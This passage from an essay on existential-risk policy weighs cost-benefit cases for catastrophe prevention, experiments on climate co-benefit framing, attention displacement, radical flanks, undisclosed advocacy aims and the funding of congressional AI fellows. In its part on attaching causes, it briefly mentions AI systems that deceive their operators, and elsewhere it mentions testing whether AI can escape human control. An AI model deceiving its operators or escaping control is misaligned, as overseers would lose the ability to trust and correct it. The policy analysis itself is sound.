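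Refuges are harder to justify by their ordinary benefits. A bunker for a few thousand survivors would save hardly anyone alive today, but it might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more, but should commit to not pressing governments to spend beyond what citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise the public may reasonably fear what longtermists would do with power and shut them out.

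### Objections to the inputs

The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is weakly supported. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. A reduction of 0.05 points would be worth $323 billion, less than the programme would cost. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points.

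The risk estimates are shaky too. Ord's 10% figure for AI covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including a future in which machines take control but leave most people alive. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10% as the risk of an event that kills at least five billion people. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, although Shulman himself expects fewer deaths from the resulting famine than the estimate they cite. Other errors may make the estimates too low, since Ord's figure for engineered pandemics leaves out any that would kill five billion people but allow humanity to recover.

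Another government might also value life differently. If a year of life in good health is valued at $100,000, the benefit is about $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a value health economists often use, the benefit would be half that, and the programme as a whole would cost more than it was worth. Shulman and Thornley argue that the $50,000 threshold is out of date and has no special authority, and they believe many parts of the programme would be worth their cost even at that value.

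A finance ministry would want to see the parts of the programme separately. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in listed costs goes to biology, and no more than $10 billion goes to AI, the largest risk by Ord's figures. A good result for the whole programme could obscure the fact that the AI budget is very cheap and valuable while the observatory costs too much. The Covid-19 argument helps here only if the pandemic measures would cut the yearly risk by a fifth.

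The cost-benefit case is also weaker outside America. Britain has about a fifth as many people, so if it bought the same programme alone, it would spend $400 billion for about $130 billion of benefit, even using the American value for a life. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost. They give the example of switching from fossil fuels to renewable energy, which Baum put among the costly measures and which they say is too expensive for one country but worthwhile for a group. That may be right, but agreements to share costs are hard to reach even when every country would gain.

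A government might not act on the calculation even if it is correct. American agencies have to weigh costs and benefits for major regulations, but most of this programme is spending, and Congress would have to vote for it. Shulman and Thornley admit that although a safer world is in almost everyone's interest, hardly anyone gains enough to campaign for it. They expect longtermists to do the campaigning, so the policy may still need supporters who care about the far future, even though the case for it doesn't depend on that concern.

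### Experiments on co-benefit framing

Baum's argument assumes that ordinary benefits can motivate people when a distant danger does not. Researchers have tested a similar idea for climate change, usually by asking members of the public.

Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants said how acting on climate change would affect their society, for example whether it would strengthen the economy or make citizens more caring. They also reported how willing they were to take political action and change their habits at home, and chose how much of a possible $150 prize to give to an environmental group. People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring and moral community, were more willing to act. These expectations were linked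 to willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change was important, and the links also appeared among the 908 participants who doubted that climate change was real.

The survey gives Baum's argument some support, with two reservations. It measured correlations, so people may have expected better results from climate action because they already favoured it. Cleaner air and less disease, the benefits that campaigners often cite, also had the weakest links with action overall.

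*Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments in the United States with 1,664 participants in total. Participants read a randomly assigned text that justified climate policy by reduced climate risk, economic gains, stronger communities or better health, then answered questions about their support for policy and willingness to act. The choice of text made almost no difference, and no average effect was statistically significant. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the larger estimates were negative, though these were not significant either.

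Bernauer and McGrath concede that other wording or another sample might give a different result, but they think the more likely explanation is that people have already heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more paragraph hardly matters, and that ideology and income shape their views more than any message. They advise governments to keep climate risk as the main justification, because promoting other benefits would use up scarce money and public attention.

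Later experiments have found some effects, but not a consistent advantage for co-benefits. In 2022, Dasandi and colleagues tested combinations of messages on 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. Health and environmental themes raised support for climate policy overall, but in the United States economic themes raised support and environmental themes lowered it, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Researchers discover how to frame climate communications* (2022). A co-benefit that raises support in one country may therefore be a poor choice in another.

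*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. The science communication group ScienceUpFirst reports, in a summary of the same title, that the most successful message stressed the scientific consensus and warned readers about false debates. Another that did well was about protecting the purity of American land, and neither message depends on jobs or health.

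In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues compared 17 ways of encouraging people to press for climate action. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), the approach with the most consistent effect was telling people that collective action had worked before and that taking part could make them feel good. Feeling good is a benefit of sorts, but it comes from campaigning rather than from the policy.

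*Linking Climate to Health Doubles Public Support, Says Report*, an article in Outlook Business, describes a survey of more than 30,000 people in four countries. A doubling would be far larger than anything Voelkel and colleagues found, and it would be unwise to plan around it unless a controlled experiment finds the same.

On balance, the experiments give little reason to expect much from a change of wording. They are less damaging to Baum's main argument, which is about what measures do. A family that insulates its house gets a lower heating bill however the measure is described, and Bain and colleagues argue that governments should build co-benefits into policies as well as talk about them. The experiments also tested the public, while Baum's measures often depend on a few officials with budgets. Climate change may be an unusually hard subject for new messages, since nearly everyone has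 heard about it for years. Bernauer and McGrath allow that framing may work better on people who know little about a subject or hold weak views on it. Most voters probably fit that description for engineered pandemics, but the climate experiments cannot show whether a health message would influence them.

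## The objection that lesser issues distract from the largest risks

A measure can bring enough ordinary benefits to justify its expense and still take up time that officials would otherwise have spent on a worse danger. This loss is the displacement term, d, in the condition b + pqV − d > v. John and another critic in the 2019 exchange thought it was a serious drawback of Dasgupta's review, but Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it was close to zero.

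### Influence as a drawback

John acknowledged that biodiversity took up little of CSER's own effort, but he worried about its effect on politicians. He argued that they had limited attention for existential risk, so if CSER told them to take biodiversity loss seriously, they would have less left for the dangers he considered genuine. On this view, a more eminent adviser does more damage. If the chairman of a Treasury review exaggerated the loss of pollinators, he could keep several departments busy for months, whereas an unknown ecologist making the same claim would probably take up far less official time. This is a difficulty for the indirect route, which depends on people with Dasgupta's kind of standing.

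Ó hÉigeartaigh first answered that he did not expect Dasgupta to present biodiversity loss as an existential risk. Another reader in CSER's discussion doubted that this would help much, arguing that when an influential person asks for attention to a minor issue, it is a distraction even if the request comes with many caveats. The reader seems right that the request would still take up a minister's time, though caveats can stop her from believing something false.

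People have since made similar complaints within AI policy. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that most decision-makers are "busy regulating bias and deepfakes" while companies race to build systems more capable than people. Another post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, argues that if legislators pass AI rules for other reasons, many people will come to believe that the rules exist to solve those problems, and that amending them to cover existential risk could be harder than writing them properly in the first place. An agency set up to catch biased hiring software, for example, would probably employ discrimination lawyers, who might not want the new job of testing whether an AI system can escape human control.

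The dispute led the reader who dismissed caveats to ask whether the field should advocate many approaches and pursue whichever ones policymakers respond to, or press only for action on the biggest risks. The reader thought the answer depended on how widely existential risk is spread across different causes, and asked for CSER's view. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that there are a few big opportunities with many small efforts behind them. This describes how opportunities are spread, so it does not answer the question about the risks.

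The spread of the risks would not settle the matter anyway, because officials are more receptive to some subjects than others. Suppose AI accounts for 10 percentage points of existential risk this century and engineered pandemics for 3, as Ord estimated, and biodiversity loss for 0.1. Suppose also that a year of advice removes a hundredth of the risk it addresses if officials act on it. The chance that they act, again invented, is 10% for AI, 50% for pandemics and 100% for biodiversity. The expected reductions, in percentage points, are:

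AI: 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01

Pandemics: 3 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.015

Biodiversity: 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001

An adviser who considered only the size of the risk would choose AI and do less good than one who chose pandemics. But work on biodiversity does the least good, even though officials do everything the adviser asks. With numbers like these, opportunism justifies working on a fairly large risk that officials already take seriously, but not on a tiny one unless that work also brings access or trust that helps with the other risks.

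### What the two sides predict

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main reply was that policymakers had room to care more about all these risks, so attention to one need not reduce attention to the others. If the critics are right, attention to the other risks should fall when attention to one rises, whereas if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, it should stay the same, or even rise as officials become more interested in risk generally.

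Both predictions depend on where the new attention comes from. Suppose extreme risks get 1% of a minister's time, and a biodiversity review takes up 5%. If the review takes time evenly from everything else, extreme risks fall only from 1% to 0.95%, and the critics have little to object to, because most of the loss falls on areas like pensions, roads and hospitals. But if the minister sets aside one meeting a month for long-term dangers and the review fills it, extreme risks may get no time at all. The objection therefore requires biodiversity and existential risk to compete for the same small share of the minister's time, not just for time in general.

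It is unclear whether Dasgupta's review distracts from the largest risks. The government had already planned it, but irreversible losses over many decades are the kind of subject that might take up a minister's monthly meeting on long-term dangers.

### Experiments with AI headlines

The best-known experiments on displacement test the reverse complaint, that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from harms AI is already causing. Some critics of existential risk research make this complaint, including the *Nature* editorial that called such research fearmongering. Price asks in reply why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

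Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw no headlines. The others read five headlines with short opening texts, either about existential risks from AI, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

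The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

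The second experiment fits the conclusion in the paper's title less well. People who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after the correction. They also rated those harms as slightly more likely, though that result was weaker still. Neither effect appeared in the larger third experiment, where the estimates were close to zero. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair description. In a press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes also makes a more careful claim than the title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

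Ratings are a lenient test of displacement because a participant can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a minister has to divide limited time between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their conclusion about distraction rests on the ratings. They also asked whether the largest risk crowds out lesser ones, whereas John claimed that lesser issues crowd out the largest. One group read only about immediate harms, but the effects Hoes and Gilardi discuss are those of the existential headlines. The two directions may well differ, since a lurid story about extinction could hold attention in a way that a report on pollinators does not.

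*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the risks of treating AI systems like people. It accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

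*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the political version of the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of existential risk leads politicians to write laws about future AI. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate AI concerns has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This is evidence that attention to one subject need not shrink when attention to the other grows. But interest in AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so attention to both could have grown even if each drew some away from the other. Politicians may also have made time for AI by spending less on nuclear weapons or pandemics.

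### Covid-19 and the pool of worry

Covid-19 was a harsher test because it dominated news and conversation within weeks. Psychologists had already proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Under a rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, worry spreads from one threat to another.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately, using surveys, Twitter posts and news articles from the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but they found little sign of a finite pool of worry.

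A 2020 poster on the same research, by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, lists 17.6 million tweets, 82,000 news articles and about 20,000 survey responses. Around 15,000 came from repeated surveys in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York between December 2019 and August 2020. The other 5,000 came from a representative American sample in April 2020.

The effects in the repeated surveys were small, however. According to the supplement to the preprint, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, even a hundredfold rise in daily Covid-19 cases was associated with only slightly more worry about climate change and slightly less thinking about it, each a change of less than a tenth of a point. With more than 15,000 responses, differences this small can be statistically significant but have little practical importance. In the American sample, people who worried more about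 Covid-19 also worried considerably more about climate change, even after the analysis allowed for party, ideology, age and income. Some of that link may exist because anxious people worry about many things. But according to the poster, the same person's worry about climate change also tended to rise with their worry about Covid-19, which is harder to explain that way.

Attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to Covid-19, on Twitter and in the news, while attention to climate change and terrorism fell. This suggests that the critics are too pessimistic when two risks are closely connected. It does not prove that interest spreads between related subjects, since lockdowns were closing businesses and gave people new reasons to discuss the economy. A ministry absorbed in bird flu might become more interested in engineered pathogens and less interested in AI. The earlier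 argument for choosing mainstream work close to the extreme risk was that officials would find the adviser more credible. Such work may also draw less attention away from the extreme risk.

Other studies disagree about whether worry about one threat reduces worry about another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and the participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19. But *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher, although more people were using Twitter. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly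 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022 and found that they expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of Covid-19. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

These results can be reconciled, because surveys measure how worried people say they are, while tweets show only what they chose to post that day. A woman whose father is in intensive care might still say in a survey that climate change frightens her, but she is unlikely to post about it that week. The people who kept posting may have been calmer, or campaigners with news to share. For an organisation that needs supporters to write letters, the drop in posts could matter even if private concern is unchanged.

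Lost attention might also eventually reduce concern. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes a study by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, who found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. A risk that people ignore should then gradually seem less serious. The weakening of the Twitter effect after 2020 suggests that people can regain interest, though climate change had already had decades of publicity. People might take longer to regain interest in an obscure risk.

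### Ministers' time

Public opinion can influence what governments do, but it is a poor guide to how they divide their time. A voter can worry about many dangers at once, but a minister can read only so many papers and a parliament can consider only so many bills in a session. Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill passed the House of Lords but ran out of time in the Commons. Changes in how much the average voter worries would not reveal this kind of displacement.

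The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied this shortage in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They argue that a government can work on many subjects at once if it leaves them to specialised agencies and committees, but that its top leaders, such as a president or the heads of a legislature, can deal with only a few at a time. Most subjects therefore stay with specialists, and policy on them changes slowly. When a subject reaches the top, policy can change abruptly, often after years in which warnings had little effect. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in American federal budgets. Most yearly changes in spending were very small. Moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict, and enormous ones were much more common.

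Their account partly supports each side of the 2019 exchange. An environment ministry team working on biodiversity takes almost nothing from a health ministry team working on pathogens, so Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that there is room for both at that level. Displacement becomes more likely when both teams need the prime minister to approve a new law in the same month. An adviser can therefore help specialists on a mainstream issue without taking much away from work on other risks, but she should be more careful about campaigning for a place on the cabinet's agenda, because getting one may use up an opportunity that does not return for years.

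Capacity also changes over time. A government can hire staff, create a committee or set up a department, as the United States did with the Department of Homeland Security after the 2001 attacks. Its attention may therefore be nearly fixed over a month but quite flexible over ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about how much policymakers could eventually care, while his critics were talking about what an influential adviser might distract them from now, so they may have disagreed less than they thought. Still, new departments are expensive, and leaders will create one only after someone has won their attention.

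Jones and Baumgartner did not study whether one global risk displaces another. To test this directly, researchers would need records of meetings, hearings and staff time from before and after a government took up an issue such as biodiversity, and comparable records from governments that did not. They would also have to separate the issue's effect from that of events such as elections. Most governments spend so few hours on existential risk that even a large proportional fall could be hard to detect.

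### Attaching one cause to another

Researchers can sometimes avoid competing for attention by making one issue part of another. The political scientist Sikina Jinnah studied this in *Climate Change Bandwagoning* (2011), the introduction to a group of articles on international environmental politics. She uses "bandwagoning" to mean deliberately expanding an international body's mission to include climate goals outside its original mandate. By 2011 climate change attracted far more money and political interest than most other environmental problems, so advocates of smaller causes had good reason to link them to it.

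One of the articles, by Alexandra Conliffe, concerns the United Nations Convention to Combat Desertification, a treaty on the degradation of dry land that had long struggled for funds and influence. Its supporters could point out that healthy soils store carbon and that restoring land helps farmers cope with a hotter climate. Another article, by Jinnah, looks at the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose staff encouraged governments to see biodiversity as a means of responding to climate change as well as something harmed by it. In both cases the smaller cause had a way into discussions where governments were already spending time and money.

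Like Baum's easy measures, this approach does not depend on credibility transferring from one issue to another. A soil scientist is still talking about soil, and officials only have to accept that soil is relevant to a goal they already have. An expert on engineered pathogens could present better ventilation or faster vaccine production as part of a plan for influenza.

The larger cause may change the smaller one. A fund that pays for stored carbon may prefer a plantation of a single fast-growing tree species, which can be worse for wildlife than the grassland it replaced. An AI safety team that joins a cybersecurity agency might get a secure budget but then have to justify it by the number of break-ins it prevents. If money ran short, the team's work on systems that deceive their operators could be cut first. This resembles the worry about AI rules passed for other reasons. The best protection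 is probably to link the two causes through a measure that serves both.

The larger cause can also lose attention. Climate negotiators who have to discuss deserts, fisheries and biodiversity may have less time for emissions. John made a similar complaint about existential risk, fearing that biodiversity would take up the little attention the field had. In 2019, though, biodiversity had a Treasury review, while advocates for existential risk were still trying to get it taken seriously. Existential risk looked more like the smaller cause, whose advocates hoped to benefit from the prominence of a larger one.

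### Purists and pragmatists

Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the field to have purists as well as people who work on accepted issues. One reason to have both is to avoid putting every effort into one strategy. The two groups might also affect each other. Social movement researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. This flank may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or discredit everyone associated with the cause.

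Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested these possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another group from the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

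Support for the moderates rose because of the other group's actions, while its more extreme demands made little difference. This is a serious problem for applying the result to existential risk. The purists Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind would ask a government to put one extreme risk first, but they would mostly do so in meetings and papers, and few would block a motorway. On this evidence, their more extreme views alone would not make the pragmatists more welcome.

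Later research on a real protest is consistent with the experiments. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. Something else may explain part of the link, since people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest, but the result makes the effect at least plausible outside an online questionnaire.

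The radicals themselves may lose support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movements that used them. A movement can accept that loss if its moderates gain more than its radicals lose. Existential risk research is much less able to make that trade, because the field is small and its members depend on a reputation for careful judgment.

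The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside funding as radical black activism grew in the 1960s. These funding decisions are closer to a government's behaviour than questionnaire answers are, since the funders had to choose where to send their money. But they were responding to a mass movement and to riots in major cities, and a Cambridge research centre in 2019 had no comparable pressure behind it.

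The contrast also works only if the audience can tell the two groups apart. Members of the public can easily distinguish Friends of the Earth from protesters sitting on a motorway, but an official may not distinguish between two researchers from the same centre, one of whom advises on bird flu while the other warns newspapers about extinction. If the second seems unreasonable, the official may take the first less seriously too. Campaign groups now brief lawmakers directly on extinction from AI under their own names, which makes the roles easier to separate. A pragmatist in a university centre could leave the alarming case to these groups, although she would still need an answer when an official asked whether she agreed.

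## The objection that the approach hides its aims or bypasses public debate

An adviser on bird flu who worries more about engineered pathogens can say so if an official asks. But officials may never think to ask, and some critics accuse people in her position of hiding their aims. Others would object even if she volunteered her aims, because they think a small group with unusual values should not have so much influence over policy, or because they fear what governments might do in the name of human survival.

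### Choosing terms, omitting motives and misleading

The charge of concealment has some support within the field. In late 2021 Matt Boyd, a New Zealand researcher on catastrophic risk, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that ministers see longtermism as somewhat esoteric. He wanted far more effort to put academic work into "policymakers' language for instrumental ends, not necessarily in strictly 'correct' ways".

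The remark looks less sinister in context. Boyd was discussing the cost-effectiveness analysis that health officials use, which compares treatments by what they cost for each extra year of healthy life. He thought that preventing extinction would do well on this test even counting only people now alive, and he wondered why governments did not apply it. He does not consider himself a strong longtermist, so he himself accepted the argument he wanted to give ministers. He was choosing terms that suited his audience, much as a doctor might talk to a smoker about seeing his grandchildren grow up and leave out the survival statistics.

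In another comment, Boyd went further, writing that even if strong longtermism motivates effective altruists, it may be useful for them to advocate a different theory of value to achieve longtermist goals. Anyone who followed this suggestion would be giving officials reasons that were not her own. Boyd's phrase "not necessarily in strictly 'correct' ways" could mean leaving out philosophical detail or saying things that are false, and he did not explain which he meant.

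Political advertisements can omit their funders' motives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a fund for candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. The fund planned advertisements about subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, and some might not mention AI. A viewer could vote for a candidate because of an accurate advertisement about his views on immigration without learning why the backers paid for it.

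Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach describe a worse case in the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022). They imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm now and could one day wipe out humanity. He fears regulation of the present harms, so he pays to promote thinkers who talk about the distant ones. He hopes people will put up with the smaller harms because they believe somebody is dealing with the big threat. He is misleading them, because his plan works only if they believe something untrue.

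An unstated motive matters most when it changes the advice. Suppose a bird flu outbreak would justify a reserve of 10 million masks, but the adviser wants 40 million because she is also worried about an engineered pathogen. If she explains this, the official can decide whether the other 30 million are worth the money. If she tells him that bird flu requires all 40 million, she has misled him into paying for something he never considered. If she recommends 10 million and doesn't mention the pathogen, he has lost very little, since an adviser with no interest in extinction would have recommended the same.

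An undisclosed aim can change the advice in ways that are hard to see. An analyst who privately cares about the next million years has a reason to choose the higher of two defensible estimates of a risk, and she may not notice doing so. Shulman and Thornley partly guard against this by choosing mostly cautious inputs and publishing them, so that a sceptical economist can redo the calculation.

The Cambridge version of the indirect route was hardly secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained it under his own name in a comment on a public web forum, and his centre has "existential risk" in its name. But few Treasury officials read such comments, and an official may know that a centre studies extinction without realising that its researchers hope to use his trust later. The adviser can mostly avoid this problem by telling him early on that she also works on worse risks and would like to discuss them some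 day. She may lose a few invitations as a result, but if he finds out by himself, he may stop trusting her on bird flu as well.

### The "Trojan horse"

Kaspersen and Wallach call longtermism a potential Trojan horse for "the vested interests of a select few", by which they mean investors and technology companies. They say they have no doubt about the good intentions of William MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism.

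Their evidence is that institutes studying existential risk from AI get much of their money from billionaires who are also building AI. They name no institute or donor, but the pattern is real. Elon Musk, for example, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. But the donations cannot show that the donors wanted to protect their profits. Leading the Future's behaviour also fits the theory badly. Its spokesman has attacked "extreme ideological gatekeepers", and its opponents include a fund that AI safety advocates set up to support candidates who want stricter rules. If its backers thought that talk of catastrophe protected them from regulation, they would have little reason to spend money against people who warn of catastrophe. The AI company Anthropic pledged $20 million to the safety advocates' fund. Its motive is harder to judge, because a company can sincerely want strict rules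 and also gain if they burden its rivals.

Kaspersen and Wallach make a better point about vague agreement in their response to *Our Common Agenda*, a report by the United Nations Secretary-General that MacAskill was involved in writing. They argue that hardly anyone could disagree with the report's call to think about the long term, and that this allowed it to avoid the questions of who should make sacrifices, how large they should be and who should decide. An adviser who asks only for "long-term thinking" is open to the same criticism. She can answer it by naming the measure she wants and what people would have to give up for it.

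### Paid fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the findings for Fortune and called this influence covert. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing the Senate's work on AI, and his three main allies on AI each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

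The arrangement is legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. It is also fairly common. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes TechCongress, another nonprofit, which has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices. TechCongress's founder copied the idea from a programme for health professionals. Congress is short of technology experts, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* points out that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap. An office that turned away every outside fellow would probably hear more from Google and Meta.

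The Horizon Institute for Public Service is one of the organisations that use Open Philanthropy's money to place fellows. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) profiled it when it was a year old and training people with technical skills for placements of one or two years. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that $2.9 million of its first funding came from Open Philanthropy, and a further $11.8 million in 2023 from another charity run by the same couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

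Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their opinions, and leaves their work entirely to the offices that host them. By the newspaper's count, nine Horizon fellows had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones. Someone close to the institute added that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

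These replies largely address the suspicion that Horizon gives its fellows instructions. They answer Stretton less well, because a funder can influence policy just by paying for more people who know and care about its subject. Nobody has shown how much difference this funding made. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

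"Covert" seems too strong for a programme that publishes profiles of its fellows, two of which mention work on export controls. But a voter who reads a senator's bill can't easily find out who paid the person who drafted it. Offices could address this by listing their outside fellows and the fellows' funders. This might also help the fellows, because links that seem harmless in one year can become a liability in another. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". A Republican senator who knew about the funding from the start could defend his fellow more easily than one who learned of it from a newspaper.

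### A small field with contested values

Disclosure would not answer the objection in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). The criticism came from inside the field, since Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER when they first circulated the paper in 2021.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential writings combine the transhumanism of its early scholars with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest total wellbeing, so a world with more happy people is better. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long run. Cremer and Kemp call this combination the techno-utopian approach and think very few people would accept it. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism,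 the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people outside the association would agree with its members.

These values can affect practical advice. Under Nick Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Someone who accepts this definition will be reluctant to recommend abandoning a technology, however dangerous it is. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest risk but recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping it. A British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, repeated the recommendation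 to policymakers. An official might have taken it for technical advice, when it also depended on a view about which futures are worth having. The example is somewhat dated, because the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of extinction, and to state their assumptions openly. They want the field to recruit people with different beliefs and backgrounds. They would also submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens and hold them until the wider public approves. They argue that citizens should have a say because citizens would bear the risks. They also expect voters to restrain extreme proposals, since hardly anyone would vote for a plan that sacrificed a billion living people to improve the odds of a distant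 utopia.

Another argument is that diverse groups make better decisions. It draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of individually better ones. But their model assumes that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better. That assumption may hold for engineers looking for the cheapest bridge, but it fails for the kind of disagreement that worries Cremer and Kemp, such as whether a future without technological progress would be a catastrophe. An assembly could still be the fairest way to settle such a disagreement, but the theorem gives little reason to expect its answer to be more accurate.

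Public caution could also reduce safety. Cremer and Kemp mention that many people think citizens are far too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If that is right, an assembly might reject a technology that would make a catastrophe less likely.

Boyd, who otherwise praised the paper, disputed its description of the field. He wrote that in five or six years of working on existential risk, he had never felt drawn to strong longtermism or transhumanism. He had moved from patient safety to public health and then to extinction, which he saw as the extreme case of the same subject. He agreed with the paper about democracy and had already proposed citizens' juries. If many researchers are like Boyd, the field is less uniform than Cremer and Kemp suggest. They could reply that the best-known books and some of the largest funders still follow the older approach, and that they never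 claimed every researcher held all of its beliefs.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case answers part of the objection, since a government can accept it without holding any of the three beliefs. But experts would still supply the probabilities, which Cremer and Kemp also distrust. Nobody can easily check a figure such as Ord's one in six for the total risk this century, and the public may mistake it for a scientific measurement.

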